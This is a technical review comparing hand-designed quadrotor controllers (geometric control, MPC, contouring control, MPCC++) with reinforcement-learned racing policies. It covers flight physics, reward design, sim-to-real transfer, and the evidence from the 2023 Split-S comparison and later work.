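# Learned quadrotor controllers that outperform hand-designed ones: the evidence and the failure modes

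## How hand-designed and learned controllers fly a quadrotor

A quadrotor is a drone that flies and steers by changing the speeds of its four propellers. It does not stay level by itself, so an onboard program called the controller has to correct it many times a second. The controller takes in the state estimate, which is the drone's computed position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in space), and puts out motor commands. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as explicit formulas or as small optimization problems that the computer solves in flight. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have instead trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error in a simulator to increase a numerical score.

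Drone racing, in which quadrotors fly through a sequence of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h, has become the main test for these networks. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a learned system that won most of its races against three human champions. Hand-designed and learned controllers start from the same physics. To interpret a result like Swift's as evidence about learning, readers need to know what each kind of controller does and how much of a learned controller people still design.

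### Thrust, torque and tilt

A propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed. Two of the four propellers spin clockwise and two counterclockwise. Each twists the frame against its own rotation, and at equal speeds the twists cancel. With $f_1$ to $f_4$ for the four thrusts, numbered around the frame, Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the total thrust $T$ and the three torques as

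$$T = f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4$$
$$\tau_{\text{roll}} = \tfrac{l}{\sqrt2}(f_1-f_2-f_3+f_4), \quad \tau_{\text{pitch}} = \tfrac{l}{\sqrt2}(-f_1-f_2+f_3+f_4)$$
$$\tau_{\text{yaw}} = \kappa\,(f_1-f_2+f_3-f_4)$$

where $l$ is the arm length and $\kappa$ is a constant of the propeller. Sum the thrusts and the drone climbs; make one side stronger than the other and it rolls or pitches; speed up one diagonal pair and it turns about its own vertical axis. For any desired thrust and torques exactly one set of propeller thrusts solves these equations, and the piece of code that finds it is the mixer. Turning (yaw) is the weak axis: its control is about ten times less effective than that of roll and pitch.

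The motion then follows from two laws, one for translation and one for rotation:

$$m\dot v = T\,R e_3 - m g\, e_3, \qquad J\dot\omega = \tau - \omega\times J\omega$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $v$ the velocity, $g$ the gravitational acceleration, $e_3$ the upward direction, $J$ the inertia matrix and $\omega$ the body rates (the speeds of rotation about the drone's three axes). The rotation matrix $R$ describes the attitude, so $Re_3$ is the direction the top of the drone points. At high speed, air drag adds another force to the first equation.

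Thrust acts only along $Re_3$, so a quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and tilting takes time. To accelerate sideways at one g without losing height, it has to tilt 45 degrees and produce about 1.4 times its own weight in thrust. Its largest sideways acceleration in level flight is $g\sqrt{k^2-1}$, where $k$ is its thrust-to-weight ratio, the maximum total thrust divided by the weight. The test drone in *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (Sun, Romero and colleagues, 2021) weighs 0.75 kg and gets up to 8.5 newtons from each of its four propellers, which gives a ratio of about 4.6.

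Every motor has a top speed, and an ordinary propeller pushes in only one direction. Within those limits, the motors must produce enough total thrust to lift the drone and the differences in thrust that rotate it. If a controller commands more total thrust than the motors can produce, all four saturate at their maximum, the differences vanish, and the controller can no longer correct the drone's attitude. Sun and colleagues say this can lead directly to loss of control. Because attitude also sets the direction of thrust, the drone leaves its intended path as well. The danger is persistent in racing because the fastest lap keeps the motors close to their limits nearly all the time.

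### Engineered controllers

The simplest hand-designed controller splits the task into nested loops. The outer loop compares the drone's position with the target and outputs a desired acceleration, which determines the desired tilt. The middle loop turns the tilt error into desired rotation rates, called body rates, and the inner loop, which runs fastest, turns the body-rate error into motor commands. Each loop is usually some form of PID controller, whose output is a weighted sum of the error (P), its accumulated total (I) and its rate of change (D). The engineer chooses the weights, called gains, for each axis and each loop. This design works well near hover, where tilt angles stay small and the equations are almost linear, but the small-angle assumption fails in fast flight.

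The inner loop has stayed in use longer than the rest of the cascade, though, and it involves more human judgment than its simplicity suggests. Betaflight, open-source firmware for racing drones, runs a PID loop on body rates. When the motors saturate, it scales down all four signals in proportion, which preserves control of rotation at the expense of thrust. It also resets the accumulated error whenever the throttle is cut. Kaufmann and colleagues had to copy such quirks into their simulator before training.

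The geometric controller replaces the small-angle approximation with formulas that hold at nearly any attitude. Lee, Leok and McClamroch (2010), in *Control of Complex Maneuvers for a Quadrotor UAV*, introduced it. It follows a planned trajectory in three steps. From the position error $e_x$ and velocity error $e_v$ it computes a desired force,

$$F = -k_x e_x - k_v e_v + m g\,e_3 + m\,a_{\text{ref}}$$

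where $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the acceleration that the plan prescribes at that moment. It then sets the thrust to the part of $F$ that lies along the drone's current axis, and takes as its desired attitude $R_d$ the one whose axis points along $F$, with the heading left free. Last, it computes a torque from the attitude error $e_R$ and the body-rate error $e_\omega$:

$$\tau = -k_R e_R - k_\omega e_\omega + \text{feedforward terms}, \qquad e_R = \tfrac12\,(R_d^{\top}R - R^{\top}R_d)^{\vee}$$

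The symbol $\vee$ only rewrites the matrix as a vector. Rotation matrices avoid the singularities of Euler angles and the ambiguity of quaternions, in which two different sets of four numbers describe the same attitude.

The feedforward terms matter a good deal for fast flight, because a controller that only reacts to errors is always late. The geometric controller also uses the derivatives of the planned trajectory. Acceleration enters the force directly, and the next two derivatives (jerk and snap) give the body rates and angular accelerations that the plan will require, so the drone begins to rotate before an error appears. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, note that many implementations omit these terms.

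Lee and colleagues proved that the attitude error shrinks exponentially from almost any starting attitude, provided the initial rotation is not too fast for the gains. The exception is an error of exactly 180 degrees, where $e_R$ is zero and so produces no correction. Every smooth controller has some such exception. The proof assumes that each propeller delivers whatever thrust the formula prescribes, so it does not cover saturation, which is what ends fast flights. The engineer supplies the trajectory and usually tunes the gains by hand; there are twelve if each axis is counted separately. Sixteen years later, *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) still uses this controller as a baseline and describes it as the reference nonlinear design for quadrotors.

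Engineers have modified the mixer to work around the saturation problem. In the version that Sun and colleagues flew, a small optimization picks the propeller thrusts that come closest to the commanded thrust and torques within the motor limits. Its weights are 10 for roll and pitch, 0.1 for yaw and 0.001 for total thrust. They chose these weights in advance so that a drone short of power would give up height first, then heading, and tilt last. They also added incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), an inner loop that measures angular acceleration and rotor speeds and adjusts the torque to make up any shortfall, without needing a model of the disturbance that caused it. Adding INDI and a model of air drag reduced position errors in real flight by more than 78 percent.

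Model predictive control (MPC) drops the fixed formula. At each cycle the computer predicts the drone's motion over a short horizon with the equations above, and searches for the sequence of commands $u_k$ that minimizes a cost such as

$$\sum_k \|x_k - x_{k,\text{ref}}\|_Q^2 + \|u_k - u_{k,\text{ref}}\|_R^2$$

without breaking the motor limits. Here $x_k$ is the predicted state and $x_{k,\text{ref}}$ the planned one, and $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights. The computer applies the first command, discards the rest and starts again. Sun and colleagues used a one-second horizon in twenty steps and hand-set weights of 200 for horizontal position, 500 for height and 1 for velocity. Besides the weights, people choose the model, the horizon, the limits and the trajectory.

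MPC accounts for the drone's limits in the problem it solves, so it copes better with plans that exceed them. In simulation, on 68 trajectories that the drone could not physically follow, MPC's average position error was 0.40 m, against 0.77 m for the geometric-style controller, and it crashed less often. On 76 feasible trajectories the two performed about equally, but the researchers had tuned them to do so. MPC also needs more computation. On the same onboard computer, it ran at 100 cycles a second, while the geometric-style controller ran at 300. MPC's solver could also fail to converge under large disturbances.

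MPC of this kind still needs a trajectory with a time attached to every point, and this requirement causes much of the difficulty in racing. Romero, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* that computing the fastest feasible trajectory through a set of gates takes minutes to hours. The resulting trajectory is also fragile because it uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has no extra thrust to catch up.

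Their answer was contouring control. It needs only a smooth path in space, with no times on it, and the path need not be one that the drone could follow exactly. The cost becomes

$$\sum_k q_c\,(e^c_k)^2 + q_l\,(e^l_k)^2 - \mu\, v_{\theta,k}$$

where $e^c$ is the distance from the path, $v_\theta$ is the speed of progress along it, and $e^l$ is a correction that keeps the computed progress honest. Minimizing this means going fast and staying near the path, and the ratio of $\mu$ to $q_c$ sets the exchange rate between them. Planning a rough path with the drone treated as a point takes about two milliseconds.

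A drone must pass through the gates but may cut the corners in between, so Romero and colleagues raised $q_c$ near each gate and lowered it elsewhere. They had first tried writing the gates as constraints, but hard constraints soon left the solver without a solution, and soft ones made the flight extremely cautious. They also added penalties on body rates and changes of thrust because the solver's output was otherwise too noisy to fly. The finished controller set a strong baseline for learned controllers, since in flight it beat both an MPC tracking a time-optimal plan and a professional pilot.

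Hand-designed controllers have also continued to develop. *MPCC++* (2024) adds safety constraints to contouring control. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) combines contouring control with trajectory tracking in a single cost function. Someone has to set the function's seven weight matrices, which cover progress, distance from the path, orientation, velocity, angular velocity, thrust and thrust rate.

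### Reinforcement learning for flight

In reinforcement learning nobody writes the control law. A policy, here a neural network, maps an observation of the situation to a command. Swift's takes in 31 numbers (the drone's state, the corners of the next gate and the previous command), passes them through two layers of 128 units and puts out four. That makes about 21,000 adjustable weights, where the geometric controller has a dozen gains, and no one could tune them by hand. Training does it, by maximizing the reward, a number computed at each time step $t$. The objective is the expected sum

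$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that near rewards count for somewhat more than distant ones.

Song and colleagues rewarded the policy at each step for the distance it gained along the straight line from the last gate to the next. They subtracted a penalty for hitting a gate and, early in training, one for fast rotation. They did not use lap time, the natural reward for a race, because an untrained network crashes long before it completes a lap.

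Training flights take place in a simulator, which integrates the equations of motion in small steps for many drones at once. Song and colleagues collected up to 25,000 steps a second this way. Swift's basic training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

Most of this work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It repeats a short cycle. The current policy, which during training picks its commands with some randomness, flies a batch of simulated steps. A separate value network estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and the difference between what followed an action and what the value network predicted is that action's advantage, $A_t$. Gradient steps then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm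 limits how far one batch can push the policy. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, so that there is nothing to gain from making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one round. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With the limit the average was 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, mainly because training on one task ended far below where it began. When training is over, the value network has done its work and only the policy goes onto the drone.

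Conditions on a real drone differ from those in simulation, mainly because real motors and air behave differently and real state estimates contain errors. The most common remedy for this reality gap is domain randomization, in which the simulator varies the drone's physical parameters between episodes so that training favors a policy that works across the whole range. Kunapuli and colleagues, for example, varied mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 20 or 40 percent. On simulated drones that varied by up to 20 percent, the policies trained this way had position errors of 11 to 12 cm, compared with 12 cm for a policy trained without variation, so this kind of variation was evidently not what made their task hard.

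A policy transfers "zero-shot" if it flies a real drone without any further training on real data. Whether that is good enough depends on how close to its limits the drone has to fly. Kaufmann and colleagues instead recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, fitted models of the differences between simulator and reality, and continued training in the corrected simulator. They did not randomize the dynamics. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, argue that any fixed policy can degrade badly when wear, a draining battery or wind takes conditions outside the range it trained on, and that the safety margins this requires make it slower. Their policy keeps training while the drone flies. Its peak speed rose from 2.0 m/s to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. That is fast learning, but 7.3 m/s is still less than half of racing speed.

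### What people still design

Humans still designed much of Swift, even though its controller is learned. Its reward has four parts and five weights, and one part rewards pointing the camera at the next gate, because its designers understood that the position estimate improves when a gate is in view. To estimate the drone's state, a Kalman filter, a standard formula for merging measurements, combines the outputs of a camera-and-IMU tracking algorithm (the IMU is the onboard set of accelerometers and gyroscopes) and a separately trained network that detects gates. The policy's four outputs are collective thrust and body rates, the same commands that human pilots give. Betaflight's hand-designed PID loop turns these commands into motor signals, with its own rule for saturation.

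This division of labor is common, but some networks command the motors directly. Ren and colleagues explain that it simplifies training and uses a well-tuned rate controller that already exists. It also limits what the policy can do, because the maximum body rate the policy can command is set in software and may be lower than the hardware could reach.

Small choices in the training set-up can matter as much as the learning algorithm. Song and colleagues tested several of them in simulation. When the gates were moved at random, a policy that observed only the next gate crashed in 23 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent for one that observed the next two. Adding a safety term to the reward, which favored passing near the center of each gate, cut crashes to 0.6 percent but made the lap on the original track about 2 percent slower. Training on nearly straight tracks first, then on harder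 ones as the crash rate fell, reduced crashes on unfamiliar tracks from 7.1 to 4.7 percent, and the safety term reduced them further to 2.6 percent.

Both kinds of controller depend on human choices, but in different places. An MPC designer writes a cost function and a model, and the computer uses them in flight to optimize about a second ahead. Someone training a policy writes a reward and a simulator, and the optimization happens beforehand, over long stretches of simulated flight, with the result stored in the network. The simulator can include any effect it can compute, such as a sagging battery or Betaflight's quirks, while an onboard optimizer needs a model simple enough to solve a hundred times a second. However, nobody can read the learned control law, and it comes without a guarantee like the geometric controller's.

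### From the first waypoints to the race track

Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) trained the earliest controller in this line at ETH Zurich and described it in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier attempts to learn quadrotor control had limited success with hovering and simple step commands. Their network had two layers of 64 units and mapped 18 numbers describing the drone's state to four rotor thrusts. They trained it on a single task, flying to the origin from a random position, attitude and velocity. Training mostly penalized distance from the target, with small penalties for velocity, rotation and control effort. To send the drone to a waypoint, they subtracted the waypoint's position from the drone's.

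The simulator was deliberately crude and left out drag. Training was unstable at high rotation speeds, so the researchers added the output of a weak hand-designed attitude controller to the network's own, and the combined output controlled the drone. From such starts, a drone with only the attitude controller flew away.

In 100 simulated recoveries from random starts, many of them at extreme attitudes, the learned controller hit the ground in 4 percent of cases and a linear MPC in 71 percent. The comparison favors the network because a linear MPC relies on the small-angle approximation and is not designed for a drone that starts upside down. The test did not include a nonlinear MPC, which could have handled such a start. Computing time is a more informative comparison, with the network taking 7 microseconds per command and the MPC about 1,000.

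The policy then flew a real quadrotor without further training, using motion capture (external cameras that measure position almost without error) to supply the state. When thrown by hand upside down at around 5 m/s, the drone righted itself, and did so more steadily than in simulation. The researchers attributed this to air drag and gyroscopic effects, which the simulator lacked. However, the drone tracked waypoints less accurately than established controllers would have. The researchers listed other effects missing from the simulator, including motors that slow down more slowly than they speed up, altered airflow near the floor, changes in the rotor speed needed to hover as the battery drained, and communication delays. Later simulators model several of these.

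Four years later, Song and colleagues applied the method to drone racing. They trained a controller with PPO in simulation and compared its lap times with those of a trajectory optimizer, which closely estimates the fastest possible lap for a given model of the drone. The polynomial planner in the table is a standard method that cannot hold the motors at full thrust because it produces smooth trajectories.

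| Simulated track | Learned policy | Trajectory optimizer | Polynomial planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPilot | 8.14 s | 8.06 s | 12.23 s |
| Split-S | 6.50 s | 6.18 s | 15.13 s |
| AirSim | 11.82 s | 11.40 s | 23.82 s |

The policy came within 5.2 percent of the optimizer on every track but did not beat it, and it had little room to do so because the simulator matched the optimizer's model exactly. The policy was more flexible, since the optimizer needed steeply more computing time as the number of gates grew and had to start over whenever a gate moved. A policy trained on shifting gates completed 97.5 percent of 1,000 new layouts with the gates displaced by the largest amount tested.

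On the real drone, however, the policy served only as a planner. The researchers recorded the trajectory it produced in simulation for the Split-S track and had an engineered controller, an MPC, follow it. The drone reached 60 km/h, with large tracking errors. This was in 2021; a direct contest between a learned and an engineered controller on one real track came in 2023.

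## Reinforcement learning against optimal control on one race track

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared one learned policy with two controllers based on optimal control, which chooses commands by minimizing a cost function over a mathematical model of the vehicle. On a quadrotor this usually means MPC. Yunlong Song, who had led the 2021 racing study, ran the comparison at the University of Zurich. The learned policy won. The researchers' explanation for the win is a broader claim than the result itself, and later work has supported part of it and weakened the rest.

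### The experiment

The first engineered controller, trajectory tracking, plans the fastest possible lap in advance and follows it with an MPC. The second is the contouring controller, which follows a path and sets its own speed along it. Angel Romero, who developed the contouring controller with colleagues and led that work, also worked on the baselines for this comparison, so they at least had an expert working on them. The learned policy is a network with two layers of 256 units. Its inputs are the drone's velocity and attitude and the positions of the corners of the next two gates, and it outputs collective thrust and body rates 100 times a second.

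All three controllers are based on the same nominal model, which treats the drone as a rigid body with simple rotor thrusts. The two MPCs use this model to predict the flight, and the policy trained in a simulator built on it. The researchers could also vary the drag and the relation between throttle and thrust during training, which is a small amount of domain randomization. They then tested each controller on the nominal model, on a more realistic one that computes the forces from the airflow over the propeller blades, and on a real drone with motion capture.

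The track was the Split-S, designed by the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher. It has seven gates, two of them stacked, and the drone has to fly through the upper one and then dive back through the lower one. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions, with a 40 ms system delay. Even the nominal tests included some random variation in thrust and drag, so the simulated drone did not exactly match the model used to develop any of the controllers. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

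| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest controller on the nominal model, but also the least reliable. It followed a plan that was optimal for almost exactly this vehicle, yet failed in more than half of its runs because it had no thrust to spare for corrections. On the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch. Contouring control could adjust its timing and failed less often, but it also lost most of its reliability when the aerodynamics differed from the model.

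On the real drone, the policy was only 0.19 s faster than contouring control, which is about as much as lap times varied (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.21 s). The two controllers differed more in how often they finished.

Engineered controllers can fly this track reliably if they fly it more slowly. In earlier work, Philipp Foehn and colleagues planned with less thrust than the drone could deliver, and their MPC succeeded every time at 6.12 s a lap. Romero and colleagues averaged 5.8 s after an expert tuned the contouring controller at the track. The learned policy was 13 percent faster than the first and 8 percent faster than the second, with no tuning on the real drone. It also crashed more often than Foehn's MPC, so the real flights don't compare the methods at equal reliability. Song and colleagues don't report how many flights the 50 and 85 percent figures are based on. In the same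 paper, the policy completed 15 of 15 laps, but on a more powerful drone that reached 12 g. It also beat three professional pilots in time trials on that drone.

### Better optimizer or better objective

Reinforcement learning could have outperformed optimal control for two reasons. It might find better solutions than an MPC solver does to the same problem, or it might optimize a better objective. An MPC usually minimizes distance from a reference, which is a proxy for racing performance, whereas a policy can train on a reward that describes the race more directly. Song and colleagues designed one test for each explanation.

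In the first experiment, they held the objective fixed. They trained a policy to follow the time-optimal trajectory, with the same quadratic cost and weights as the MPC, until it stopped improving. The MPC tracked the trajectory more accurately and with less variation between trials on both the nominal and the realistic model. The policy still cleared every gate on the nominal model and matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 s. Both controllers failed on the realistic model, so learning with the same objective as the MPC did not prevent failure there.

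The second test used the same learning algorithm with two objectives. One policy was trained to track the trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates. Neither was trained with domain randomization, so that could not explain a difference in robustness. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed. The gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. It had also learned to fly nearer the middle of each gate, where an error of a few centimeters does no harm.

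Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning outperforms optimal control because it "optimizes a better objective." They attributed optimal control's weaker performance to its usual split between a planner, which computes a trajectory or path, and a controller, which follows it. When the vehicle doesn't behave as the model predicts, the controller keeps following a reference that may no longer be feasible.

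### The gate-progress reward

The objective that made the difference fits on one line. At time step $k$ the policy receives

$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where $g_k$ is the center of the next gate, $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are the drone's previous and current positions, $\omega_k$ is its body rate and $b = 0.01$. The first two terms give the distance the drone has gained on the gate, and the last discourages needless rotation. Take a drone that flies straight at a gate at 20 m/s. At 100 steps a second it closes 0.2 m per step. If it is also rotating at 5 rad/s, it loses 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the reward for that step is 0.15.

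A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the flight, and finishing the episode adds 10. The penalty for hitting a gate equals the reward for 10 m of progress, or half a second of flying at 20 m/s, and the drone also loses any reward it would have received afterwards. The reward also slightly favors passing through the center of each gate, because a drone that passes 0.3 m to the side gets no reward for the last 0.3 m.

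The formula has no time term, so over a full lap the gains add up to roughly the length of the course, however fast the drone flies. A faster drone still collects more reward, because it passes more gates before the episode reaches its maximum length and because the discount factor favors early rewards. Gate progress is therefore also a stand-in for lap time, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. It is an imperfect one, given that the policy was 0.22 s slower than trajectory tracking on the nominal model. Its advantage is that it prescribes neither a path nor a schedule, so a drone that a gust has pushed off line still gains the most by heading for the next gate from wherever it is.

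Ordinary MPC solvers cannot use this reward. They follow gradients, which requires a smooth cost, but this reward's target jumps to the next gate the moment the drone passes the current one.

To show which positions each controller favored, the researchers mapped its value function, or expected future reward. Starting from one state shortly before the third gate, they varied only the drone's horizontal position in the calculation and plotted the estimate at each point. The estimates came from the value network for the policies and from the negative of the optimal cost for the MPC. Under the tracking objective, the maps for the MPC and the policy both peak at the reference position and fall off with distance. They don't reflect the gate, since moving it half a meter without moving the reference would not change the tracking cost. Under the gate-progress objective, the values are high along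 a corridor through the opening and low near the frame. The plots show how a controller can optimize its objective exactly and still hit the gate, but they illustrate the argument more than they test it because they come from a single state at a single gate.

### What else could explain the gap

The two tests rule out better optimization as the sole reason learning wins. They show less clearly why the gate-progress objective is better, because it differs from the tracking objective in several ways at once.

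Both tests used about the most fragile reference available, a time-optimal trajectory that passes close to the gate edges. A controller that follows it closely has little room for error. This is a good reason not to track that plan at the limit, but a weaker reason to give up plans altogether, since Foehn's MPC had followed a slower one without crashing. The gate-progress objective also penalizes collisions, while the tracking cost doesn't include the gates. Some of the benefit might therefore come from including the gates in the optimization problem, with or without a reference.

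Delay may also have mattered. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels 0.8 m in 40 ms. Song and colleagues measured the real drone's delay and trained the policy with it, but they describe no matching correction for the two baselines. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing system that also has an MPC follow a time-optimal trajectory. In that system, a small predictor uses recent commands to correct the state estimate for delay before the MPC starts its calculation, and the paper reports that this step was crucial for following the trajectory properly.

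Horizon length is a deeper problem for the explanation. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) attributes the difficulties of MPC to its need for an accurate model and to its computing load in flight, which limits it to relatively short-horizon objectives. A policy's reward extends over the whole flight. Song and colleagues therefore changed both the objective and the horizon when they moved from tracking MPC to a gate-progress policy.

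The experiments cover three of the four pairings of controller and objective: MPC with tracking, learning with tracking, and learning with gate progress. The fourth, an MPC that maximizes gate progress, would show whether the objective is enough by itself, but it required a different kind of solver.

### Gate progress without learning

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, supplied the missing combination. Their solver, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), needs no gradients. It takes the command sequence from the previous cycle, makes thousands of randomly altered copies and simulates each one on the model. It then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-J/\lambda}$, where $J$ is its cost. With a small $\lambda$, the lowest-cost copies dominate the average. In simulation they used 8,192 copies, each 0.6 s long.

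Gate progress alone did not work as an objective in this setting. Once much of the predicted flight lay beyond the current gate, optimizing progress toward the next gate could pull the drone off line before it passed through the current one. The researchers had to add a penalty on distance from the gate for predicted positions near it.

With that addition, the gate-progress controller flew three simulated laps of a Split-S track in 17.16 s. Contouring control took 17.10 s with a conventional solver and 17.43 s with MPPI. The new objective therefore matched the old one without needing a reference path, but it did not make the drone faster. On a small circular track in the real world, the gate-progress controller took 6.56 s, against 5.84 s for contouring control with the conventional solver and 7.13 s with MPPI, which was limited to 2,048 copies on the onboard computer. These real-world times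 do not rank the controllers cleanly, because contouring control with the conventional solver beat the computed optimum of 6.33 s, probably by cutting inside the waypoints, while the gate-progress controller passed closer to them.

This result is evidence against the simplest reading of the 2023 paper, that the advantage comes from the objective alone. It doesn't settle the question of robustness, because the researchers report no success rates under a mismatched model, where the learned policy had been far ahead.

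### Gates as constraints

Another line of work kept the reference path and changed how the controller handles the gates. The original contouring controller applies a heavier penalty near each gate and constantly trades safety against speed. It needs two tuning parameters per gate plus four more, for a total of 18 on the Split-S track. *MPCC++*, which Romero helped develop a year after the comparison with reinforcement learning, replaces those penalties with a tunnel.

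The tunnel runs around a smooth centerline through the gates. It is wide in open space and narrows at each gate to fit inside the frame. At every predicted position, four inequalities keep the drone inside the tunnel, so the designers could set a low penalty for leaving the centerline and let the drone cut corners. The prediction must also end, 0.8 s ahead, on a loop through the gates that the drone is known to be able to fly, so in theory the controller always has a safe way to continue. The designers also fitted a simple model of the remaining aerodynamic forces to real flight data, and used an automatic search over 600 simulated three-lap runs to choose the eight remaining parameters.

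They flew the result on the same track, with the same type of drone as in the 2023 comparison.

| Controller on the real drone | Lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, 2023 comparison | 5.54 s | 50% |
| Contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| MPCC++, nominal model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++, with fitted aerodynamics | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy, 2023 comparison | 5.35 s | 85% |

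The lap times of MPCC++ and the learned policy differ by 0.03 s, far less than the variation between laps. In the middle rows, automatic tuning alone did little for the old contouring controller, so poor tuning does not seem to have been its main handicap. Most of the improvement came with the tunnel, using the same nominal model, while the fitted aerodynamics gained only 0.03 s. This fits the view of Song and colleagues that the formulation of the problem matters more than the solver, but it contradicts their stronger claim that a planned path inherently limits a controller, because MPCC++ still follows one.

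The comparison is less even than the table suggests. The designers tuned MPCC++ in a simulator fitted to real flights, whereas the 2023 policy had trained only on the nominal model. They took the policy's figures from the earlier paper. The difference between 100 and 85 percent is also uncertain. They flew ten runs of three laps, and a controller with an 85 percent chance of completing each run would complete all ten about one time in five. Counting laps instead of runs would overstate the evidence, because laps within a run are not independent.

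The theoretical guarantee does not fully carry over to the real drone either, because the proof assumes hard walls and the designers flew with soft ones, which steeply penalize crossing instead of forbidding it. They used soft walls because a solver with only a few milliseconds cannot always satisfy hard ones, and small errors in the model can put the drone slightly outside them.

MPCC++ also took a lot of work, because its designers had to keep the solver within its time limit, handle cases where it found no solution, compensate for delays, and convert its output into the thrust and body-rate commands that the inner loop accepts. They suspect that this conversion significantly affects performance, and a learned policy avoids it by producing those commands directly. Tuning took considerably longer than training a policy because the solver cannot run in large batches on a graphics processor.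 The advantage they stress is that an operator can change the tunnel's width between flights to trade speed for safety without retuning.

Engineered controllers have since improved on MPCC++. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) addresses the short horizon by reusing earlier laps. The controller stores the states it passed through and the cost of finishing from each. On the next lap, every prediction must end among the stored states, and the stored cost is added to the total. This gives the MPC an estimate of what lies beyond its horizon, much as a value network does during training. On a small real drone flying a figure eight, the method started from an aggressively tuned MPCC++ and cut the average lap from 6.45 to 6.06 s. Rewarding speed alone failed here too. In simulation, the drone cut corners more with each lap and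 missed two of its seven gates on the third. A penalty for straying from the centerline near the gates only delayed the first miss to the fifth lap. When the researchers also gave the controller copies of the stored states shifted to the other side of the centerline, so that predictions could end there too, the drone cleared every gate on all ten laps.

*DQ-MPCC* (Guevara, Recalde and colleagues, 2026) improved contouring control by changing only its mathematical formulation. It expresses position and attitude errors together, in the frame of the desired pose, whereas the standard version treats them separately. With the same settings in simulation and on the real drone, the new controller's fastest lap of an eight-gate circuit was 10.5 percent quicker than that of a conventional contouring controller. In the flights the new controller completed, every gate crossing stayed within the safety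 margin, which the conventional controller exceeded. Neither of these teams flew a learned policy on its track, so it is unclear whether their controllers would now beat one.

### An optimizer inside a learned policy

If the objective matters more than the optimizer, an MPC trained on the gate-progress reward should be able to race like the learned policy. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, trained one by making it the last stage of a policy. A neural network reads the same observations as before but outputs the weights of a quadratic cost instead of commands. The MPC then computes the command by minimizing that cost on its model of the drone, within the motor limits. The solver is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the weights would change the command. This lets PPO adjust the network through the solver,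 and no person has to write the cost.

On the real Split-S track, this hybrid averaged 5.40 s with a success rate of 87.5 percent, and a plain network trained on the same reward averaged 5.39 s with 85.7 percent. The percentages fit seven successes out of eight and six out of seven, so each controller may have failed only once. The two were equally good, as far as such small samples can show. An optimizer can race as well as a network when its cost function is learned by training on gate progress.

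The hybrid also helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of the horizon. Its MPC looks only two steps ahead, so the learned cost has to account for everything that matters later. On a simple hovering task, the researchers found that a linear formula could accurately predict the learned cost terms from the slope and curvature of the value function. The network had in effect condensed the long-term consequences into a cost that an optimizer with a very short horizon could use. The controller of Zhao, Guan and Li had the gate-progress objective and a horizon of 0.6 s but nothing that accounted for what came afterwards, which may be why its objective gave it no clear advantage.

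The optimizer adds a model of the drone that still works in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, Romero and colleagues flew drones through a vertical course where a gust pushed them with 1.5 times their weight over a two-meter stretch. No controller had trained with wind. The hybrid succeeded in 83 percent of runs, the plain network in 6.5 percent, and an MPC tracking a time-optimal trajectory in none. They also started drones from a much larger area than the policies had trained on. On a horizontal course, the hybrid then succeeded in 90 percent of runs, the network in 75 percent and the tracking MPC in 65 percent. On the vertical course without wind, the tracking MPC succeeded most often, in 72 percent of runs against 64 for the hybrid and 54 for the network. But it flew at less than half their speed, because it dropped through the course instead of flipping over and thrusting downward.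 The hybrid also tolerated changes in mass, inertia and maximum body rate better than the plain network. Training the network with gusts and a wider range of starting points might have narrowed these gaps.

Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 21 minutes for the plain network, and computing each command took 13.5 ms instead of 0.5 ms. The solver can enforce limits on commands but not on positions, so it has no equivalent of the tunnel in MPCC++.

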